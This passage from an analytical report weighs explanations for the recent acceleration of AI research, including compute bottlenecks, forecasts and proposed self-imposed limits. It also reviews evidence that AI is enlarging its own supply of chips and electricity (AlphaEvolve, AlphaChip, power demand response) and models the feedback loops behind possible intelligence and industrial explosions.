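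A backlog from a two-year delay could account for most of the apparent acceleration, though perhaps not all of it. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.05 from January 2024 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 from then to November. Spread evenly over the whole period, the combined drop is about 0.06 a year, which is 2.6 times the rate before February 2026 instead of 7.1 times.

If gw is right, a missing research result, rather than a shortage of compute, limited OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025. The company had chips that it didn't know how to use well for pretraining. More researchers, or better ones, might have found the result sooner.

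nostalgebraist has a different explanation for Anthropic, whose scores sped up about a year after OpenAI's. OpenAI's change came with its first reasoning models trained with large-scale RL, and nobody credited coding agents for it, since agents were still poor. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from RL later. Its slope before the change had been a little higher than OpenAI's, and so it is after the change, which would explain how Anthropic caught up and took the lead. The industry's best scores, meanwhile, have not sped up twice. If they had, they would now be rising at four times the original rate.

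The explanations make different predictions:

| Main cause | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | Anthropic's scores in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | keeps falling at least as fast as in 2026 | rise faster still as better models do more of the research |
| Backlog of pretraining work | falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog | no prediction |
| Late arrival of large-scale RL | no prediction | keep rising at the new rate |

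Nostalgebraist predicts a lasting change in slope, so the internal models that are evidence against a single jump are not evidence against this explanation. A better test would look at skills that RL doesn't train. When Epoch AI studied the acceleration of 2024, one of its four measures, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no change. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL had not focused on. If Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen faster only on the kinds of task it uses for RL, nostalgebraist's explanation would look much stronger, since AI assistance should help more broadly, including with pretraining.

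The backlog is a convincing explanation for a good part of the bend in OpenAI's loss, because it fits the known history and the date. The evidence on Anthropic is harder to weigh. METR accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and RL could be one of them. Its reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are redacted. The explanations are also compatible, since AI assistance may have helped OpenAI clear its backlog and Anthropic build the tasks and software that large-scale RL needs.

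### How far the acceleration counts against a compute limit

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong new evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

A moderate rise in ECI recently brought a large rise in useful research labour, adjusted for quality. Davidson now thinks the link between the two is much stronger than he previously thought.

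A shortage of compute would appear in the step from research labour to total research effort. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour, with no sign of a compute bottleneck, rules out the strong views some economists have held about such bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that takes effect somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. Nor does it show what would happen to methods that work only at larger scale if training runs stopped growing. He changes his view of this stage only slightly.

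Some of the recent progress came from improvements, such as those in RL, that were easier to make than earlier ones. This suggests that research effort yields more capability than Davidson had thought. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration must attribute more of it to these higher returns on research effort, since something must have caused it. That doesn't quite follow if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute, as Tadepalli supposes, because total research effort would then have risen for another reason.

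The standard formula for research effort shows which values of σ are consistent with the measurements. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, measured in logarithms, it has raised the overall pace by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. With training compute still contributing half of the old pace, software progress must have sped up by a factor of (1.74 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 2.5. The table compares this factor with the speedup the formula gives for each value of σ when compute and labour have equal weight and AI multiplies labour by 12, the figure from the staff polls.

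| σ | Speed of software progress with 12 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Highest possible overall pace, compared with October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | already exceeded |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 16 | 4.9 times |
| 1 | 3.5 | none | no limit |

A σ of 0.5 doesn't fit the measurements, because the speed-up of 2.5 is already above the ceiling that value implies. A σ of 0.7, the value for manufacturing, fits almost exactly, and it would allow the overall pace to rise by only another 70 percent while training compute keeps growing as before. At 0.8, the cap would be about five times the pace of October 2026. The measurements are therefore evidence against the strictest claims about compute, but they are compatible with a cap that a company could reach within a few years.

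These results depend on several uncertain inputs. If AI had multiplied research labour by only 6, σ would have to be about 1 to produce the same speed-up, and there would be no cap. If compute has a weight of 0.67 instead of one half, the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 drops to about 2.5, so σ would have to exceed 0.7. If the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3, software progress has sped up only about 1.5-fold, and even a σ of 0.5 remains possible. The same is true with Tadepalli's 44 percent share, which gives a 1.7-fold speed-up. The case against a strict compute limit therefore depends on the accuracy of METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it.

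Cotra's tenfold estimate can't help to choose between the rows, because it assumes that σ is 1. Measuring research labour at several dates, without relying on staff opinion, would help. If each further increase in labour raised the pace of progress by less than the one before, the company would be approaching a ceiling.

### Forecasts after the assessment

The assessment changed several published forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo,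 the member who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. All the group's forecasters now expect it during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

Ege Erdil, an economist and co-founder of Mechanize, has long held the opposing view. In April 2025 he put the automation of all remote work at around 2045, partly because he expected research to depend heavily on compute and on real-world experience. That forecast predates these measurements, and remote work covers much more than AI research, so the gap between 2027 and 2045 overstates the disagreement about research. But the gap does show how much depends on the last two rows or so of the table above. If compute limits research to a small multiple of its present pace, AI could replace every researcher in 2027 and still be decades away from doing most other jobs. If there is no limit, or a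 very high one, replacing researchers could lead to AI that can do most other jobs within a few years.

Other forecasters fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. The sceptics have a reasonable case as long as the strongest evidence comes from tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. An AI that improves quickly on those tasks may still choose research directions badly, and people would then remain the limit on progress regardless of chip supply.

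### Limits that companies would set themselves

Companies could also choose to slow progress. Pachocki proposed that each developer adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Sam Altman hopes the whole field will agree to such limits. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica summarises two of them: companies would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Under such a limit, more chips, money or researchers would not raise capability past the agreed level until the developer had reached its milestone. Progress would then depend on work on understanding and monitoring models, even if none of the five inputs had run short.

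## Case evidence on AI enlarging its own supply of chips and electricity

AI already helps people design chips, write the code that runs on them and schedule work in data centres, but most growth models hold the stock of chips fixed while AI improves the software. If AI's help became large enough, it could relieve a shortage of compute, and the shortage would last only until that relief arrived.

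### Organisms that change their own limits

Biologists use the term *niche construction* when organisms alter their surroundings in ways that change the conditions for their own growth. The usual example is a beaver dam, which turns a stream into a pond that hides the lodge entrance from predators and lets the beavers reach more trees by water. The valley can then support more beavers, and their young inherit the pond. But organisms can also harm themselves this way. In the laboratory, some soil bacteria of the genus *Paenibacillus* make their growth medium so acidic that the whole population soon dies, unless a buffer keeps the acidity steady.

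New AI models benefit from improvements that earlier ones made, such as a better circuit or a faster piece of code. Expansion can also hinder further expansion, because a large data centre can turn its neighbours against the next one, and local opposition has already blocked some projects.

The comparison with beavers fails because people build the power stations that AI models use, whereas beavers build their own dams. Companies order power stations because they expect a profit, investors pay for them, construction workers build them, and officials can refuse permits. So far, models have affected their own supply of chips and electricity mainly through code and designs that people chose to use.

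### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini language models write programs. Automatic tests score each program, and the models then revise the best ones. The method therefore works only where a computer can measure the result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives figures for two programs that the company put to use.

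AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking machines when assigning jobs in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle, and the formula leaves less capacity idle in this way. Google tested it in a simulator, then introduced it across its data centres and measured the effect. On average it recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Because the formula balances processors against memory, much of the gain is presumably in ordinary computing rather than AI chips.

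The other program concerns matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide a large multiplication into pieces that suit Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Engineers timed the code on real TPUs and kept half of the input sizes out of the search to test whether the improvement also applied to them. The multiplication code, or *kernel*, ran 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5 percent of training time. The search also replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

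Both savings are small compared with the growth of supply. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 0.7 percent in a little over two days and by 1 percent in about three. Repeated savings would matter much more. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1 percent every week for a year, the same chips could do about 1.7 times as much training, although the easiest savings would probably run out first.

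AlphaEvolve has also been used in chip design. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Ordinary design software later found the same saving independently, so the chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. The system proposed another circuit, which Google built into its next generation of TPUs. In two days it also found better rules for managing a chip's fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. The semiconductor company Substrate used it to get a several-fold speedup in simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto wafers. Google DeepMind doesn't report how much faster or more efficient any chip became as a result.

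### Code for Nvidia's chips

Other developers now use AI agents to write kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest entry for Nvidia's B200. Agents searched for the code with the lowest average delay across the contest's input sizes. People set the goal, built the tests, collected reference material and decided which results to accept. When progress stalled, the people switched between GPT and Claude models or had agents debate each other.

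The division of labour was much the same as inside AI companies. Kernels are a favourable case for AI because an agent can learn within minutes whether its code is faster, while a chip designer may wait months for a manufactured chip.

### The dispute over AI-assisted chip layout

The evidence is weaker for *macro placement*, the step in chip design where engineers position large blocks such as memory. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an RL system, later named AlphaChip, could do this in under six hours. They said its layouts were comparable or superior to human ones in power consumption, performance and area.

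In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, chip design specialist Igor Markov objected that Google's paper withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended the work in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), arguing that an earlier replication had skipped pretraining on other chips, used too little compute and tested the system on older manufacturing technologies.

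*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, updated in late 2025) reports a stronger test by the same team that ran the replication. The researchers started from Google's own pretrained model, doubled the recommended length of training, and collected training experience with 256 parallel processes, up from 26. They also added test designs for chips with 7-nanometre features and used a commercial design tool to measure the power, performance and area of the finished layouts.

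Human experts still did better than AlphaChip, and so did *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. Annealing also needed much less compute. Part of annealing's success came from better engineering. The team's new version scored up to 26 percent better than its earlier one in the same time, with a quarter of the computing resources.

Google disputes the criticism and says that an investigation by *Nature* "found entirely in our favor", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Markov replied that the main concerns remained unanswered. The chip company MediaTek has adopted the method, but it says in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that it extended AlphaChip and combined it with the industry's best practices, so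 any benefit can't be credited to AlphaChip alone.

On public designs, the best available evidence is that AlphaChip doesn't beat older methods. It may work better on Google's own designs, but outsiders can't test it on those. Google's measurements of AlphaEvolve are more convincing because they compare new code with code the company was already using, although no outsider has checked the measurements.

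### Data centres that use less power at peak times

A data centre can also use spare capacity on the existing grid. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A site that promises to reduce its load during peak hours may be able to connect before the utility builds anything new.

Emerald AI makes software that lowers data centers' power use when electricity demand peaks. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Arizona, the software slowed or paused non-urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips. Measured power use fell by 25 percent for three hours of peak demand, while the remaining work stayed within agreed performance limits. The cluster was small compared with a gigawatt site, and a single large training run is harder to slow down piece by piece than a mixture of smaller jobs.

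Idle chips are expensive, but cutting a site's load only during the grid's busiest hours can cost a developer very little. Suppose a site needs 100 MW, but the grid can supply only 75 MW during the 50 busiest hours of the year. Cutting the load by a quarter in those hours would give up 1,250 megawatt-hours, or 0.14 percent of the site's yearly use. Running at 75 MW for a year while waiting for a larger connection would give up 219,000 megawatt-hours, or 175 times as much.

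Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American power systems could take on 76 GW of new load if the new users accepted cuts of about 0.25 percent in their annual electricity use. The estimate concerns generating capacity, so a weak local power line could still delay a particular site.

AI contributes little to this solution, which depends mainly on scheduling software and on utilities willing to offer flexible contracts. AI may contribute more to running the grid. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that works out how to send power through a grid without breaking its physical limits. The improved network found a workable answer in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. This could save grid operators computing time, but it doesn't show how many more megawatts a grid could deliver.

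### Three feedback loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways AI could increase the compute available to its successors: writing better software, designing better chips or, with robots, building more chip factories. They also estimate whether each could sustain accelerating progress by itself and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

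| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to produce the new chips in quantity | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The delay for chip technology comes mostly from manufacturing. Existing factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many new chips as are already in use. Chip design is also harder to automate than software, because experienced engineers teach much of the knowledge to their apprentices without recording it in a data set.

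The slowest loop has the best odds because physical production can copy itself. If robots could do every job involved in making robots and chip factories, twice as many robots would build twice as much. The estimate for chip technology is based on the historical record, where each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. The odds are judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The last column is even further from practical planning, since at today's power use per chip, 100,000 times as many chips would need roughly 100 times as much energy as humanity now consumes.

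### A cycle of months against a cycle of years

The delay matters more than the gain because of how growth compounds. Ord gives the formula for the doubling time of a feedback loop:

doubling time = length of one cycle / log₂(gain per cycle)

A loop's growth rate is the logarithm of its gain per cycle divided by the length of the cycle, so halving the length speeds up growth as much as squaring the gain. A loop that gives a tenfold gain every four years would need a hundredfold gain per cycle to match one that gives tenfold every two years.

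The table compares two hypothetical loops. In one, better software raises effective compute 1.3-fold every three months, and in the other, new factories raise the supply of chips tenfold every four years. The middle column assumes software improvements get harder to find, so each cycle's logarithmic gain is 15 percent smaller than the last.

| Years | Software, constant gain | Software, shrinking gain | Factories |
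|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 67 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 8 | about 4,400 | 5.7 | 100 |

If each cycle brings the same gain, software goes through 16 cycles and improves 67-fold before the first new factories open. The factories would need to be finished in 2.2 years to keep up. If the gains shrink, software never reaches a sixfold improvement, and the factories overtake it as soon as they open. A short delay therefore helps only while each cycle still brings a worthwhile gain.

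The two loops can also reinforce each other. Ten times as many chips for experiments would raise any limit on research effort tenfold, so new factories could restart software progress that had stalled for lack of experiments.

A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so if AI replaced human researchers in 2027, factories that it planned that year would open in 2031 or 2032. Until then, AI would depend on factories that people had already planned, plus whatever better designs could get out of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concentrates on software because a company can use better software in its research almost at once.

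### Feedback through the whole economy

In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI also raises economic output, which pays for more compute for training, experiments and inference. Growth also produces more data. "Output" can mean a country's income or a single company's revenue, so Anthropic's use of its revenue to buy compute is a small-scale example of the same process.

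In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips help software researchers. Growth accelerates without limit if these links and the extra income together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

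Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain growth can sustain it together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent through faster software research. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 percent. If every 1 percent also leads to a further 0.5 percent through better chips and higher income, each round is 1.1 times the size of the last and growth can sustain itself.

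But the 0.5 percent might take four years to come back. In that case, the software loop quickly turns the first 1 percent into 2.5 percent, and four years later the slower links return half of that, 1.25 percent, to start the next round. The effect grows by only a quarter every four years, which is too slow to call an explosion even though the return is above the threshold.

Ord's objection to models with continuous feedback applies to the six-year forecast, because six years leave time for only one generation of new chip factories. The simulation is more useful as a sign that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The main dispute is whether AI can take over physical work that quickly.

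### The case for an industrial explosion

An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how research done by AI could lead to one. It estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and argues that AI could therefore produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Better robots, materials and manufacturing methods would follow, and industry would expand with them.

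Construction time may limit how quickly AI can enlarge its own supply of chips and electricity. Software can shorten the design of a factory, but crews still have to pour concrete, install equipment and test the finished lines. xAI built a data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can speed up some of this work. No advanced chip factory has been built with comparable speed. Such a factory needs far more specialised machinery, and the suppliers of that machinery would also have to expand.

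Permits are another obstacle, since better engineering doesn't shorten hearings and appeals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the American drug regulator's meeting on the Pfizer vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic, which took place almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. A month is still very short for such a decision, so the example also shows how much a government can speed up in an emergency. Permits would therefore slow an industrial explosion only as long as governments wanted them to.

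The shortage of physical labour is harder to remove by decree. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip production last, partly because robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI progress. Building a chip plant also involves long sequences of varied tasks. A robot that succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time would complete 50 steps in a row only 8 percent of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. AI could direct human workers in the meantime, and might make them more productive, but it can't quickly increase the number of electricians and pipefitters.

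People who take these objections seriously can still expect very large changes. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "slow" view and a "fast" view, though many sceptics hold neither. On the slow view, AI progress accelerates only after machines have automated the physical work of the whole AI supply chain, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. On the fast view, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes until afterwards.

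The slow view is easier to check in advance. If it is right, chip factories, power plants and robot production would have to multiply before AI became extremely capable, and this growth would be visible years ahead in permits, equipment orders and building sites. On the fast view, these signs could look ordinary until the software had already improved enormously.
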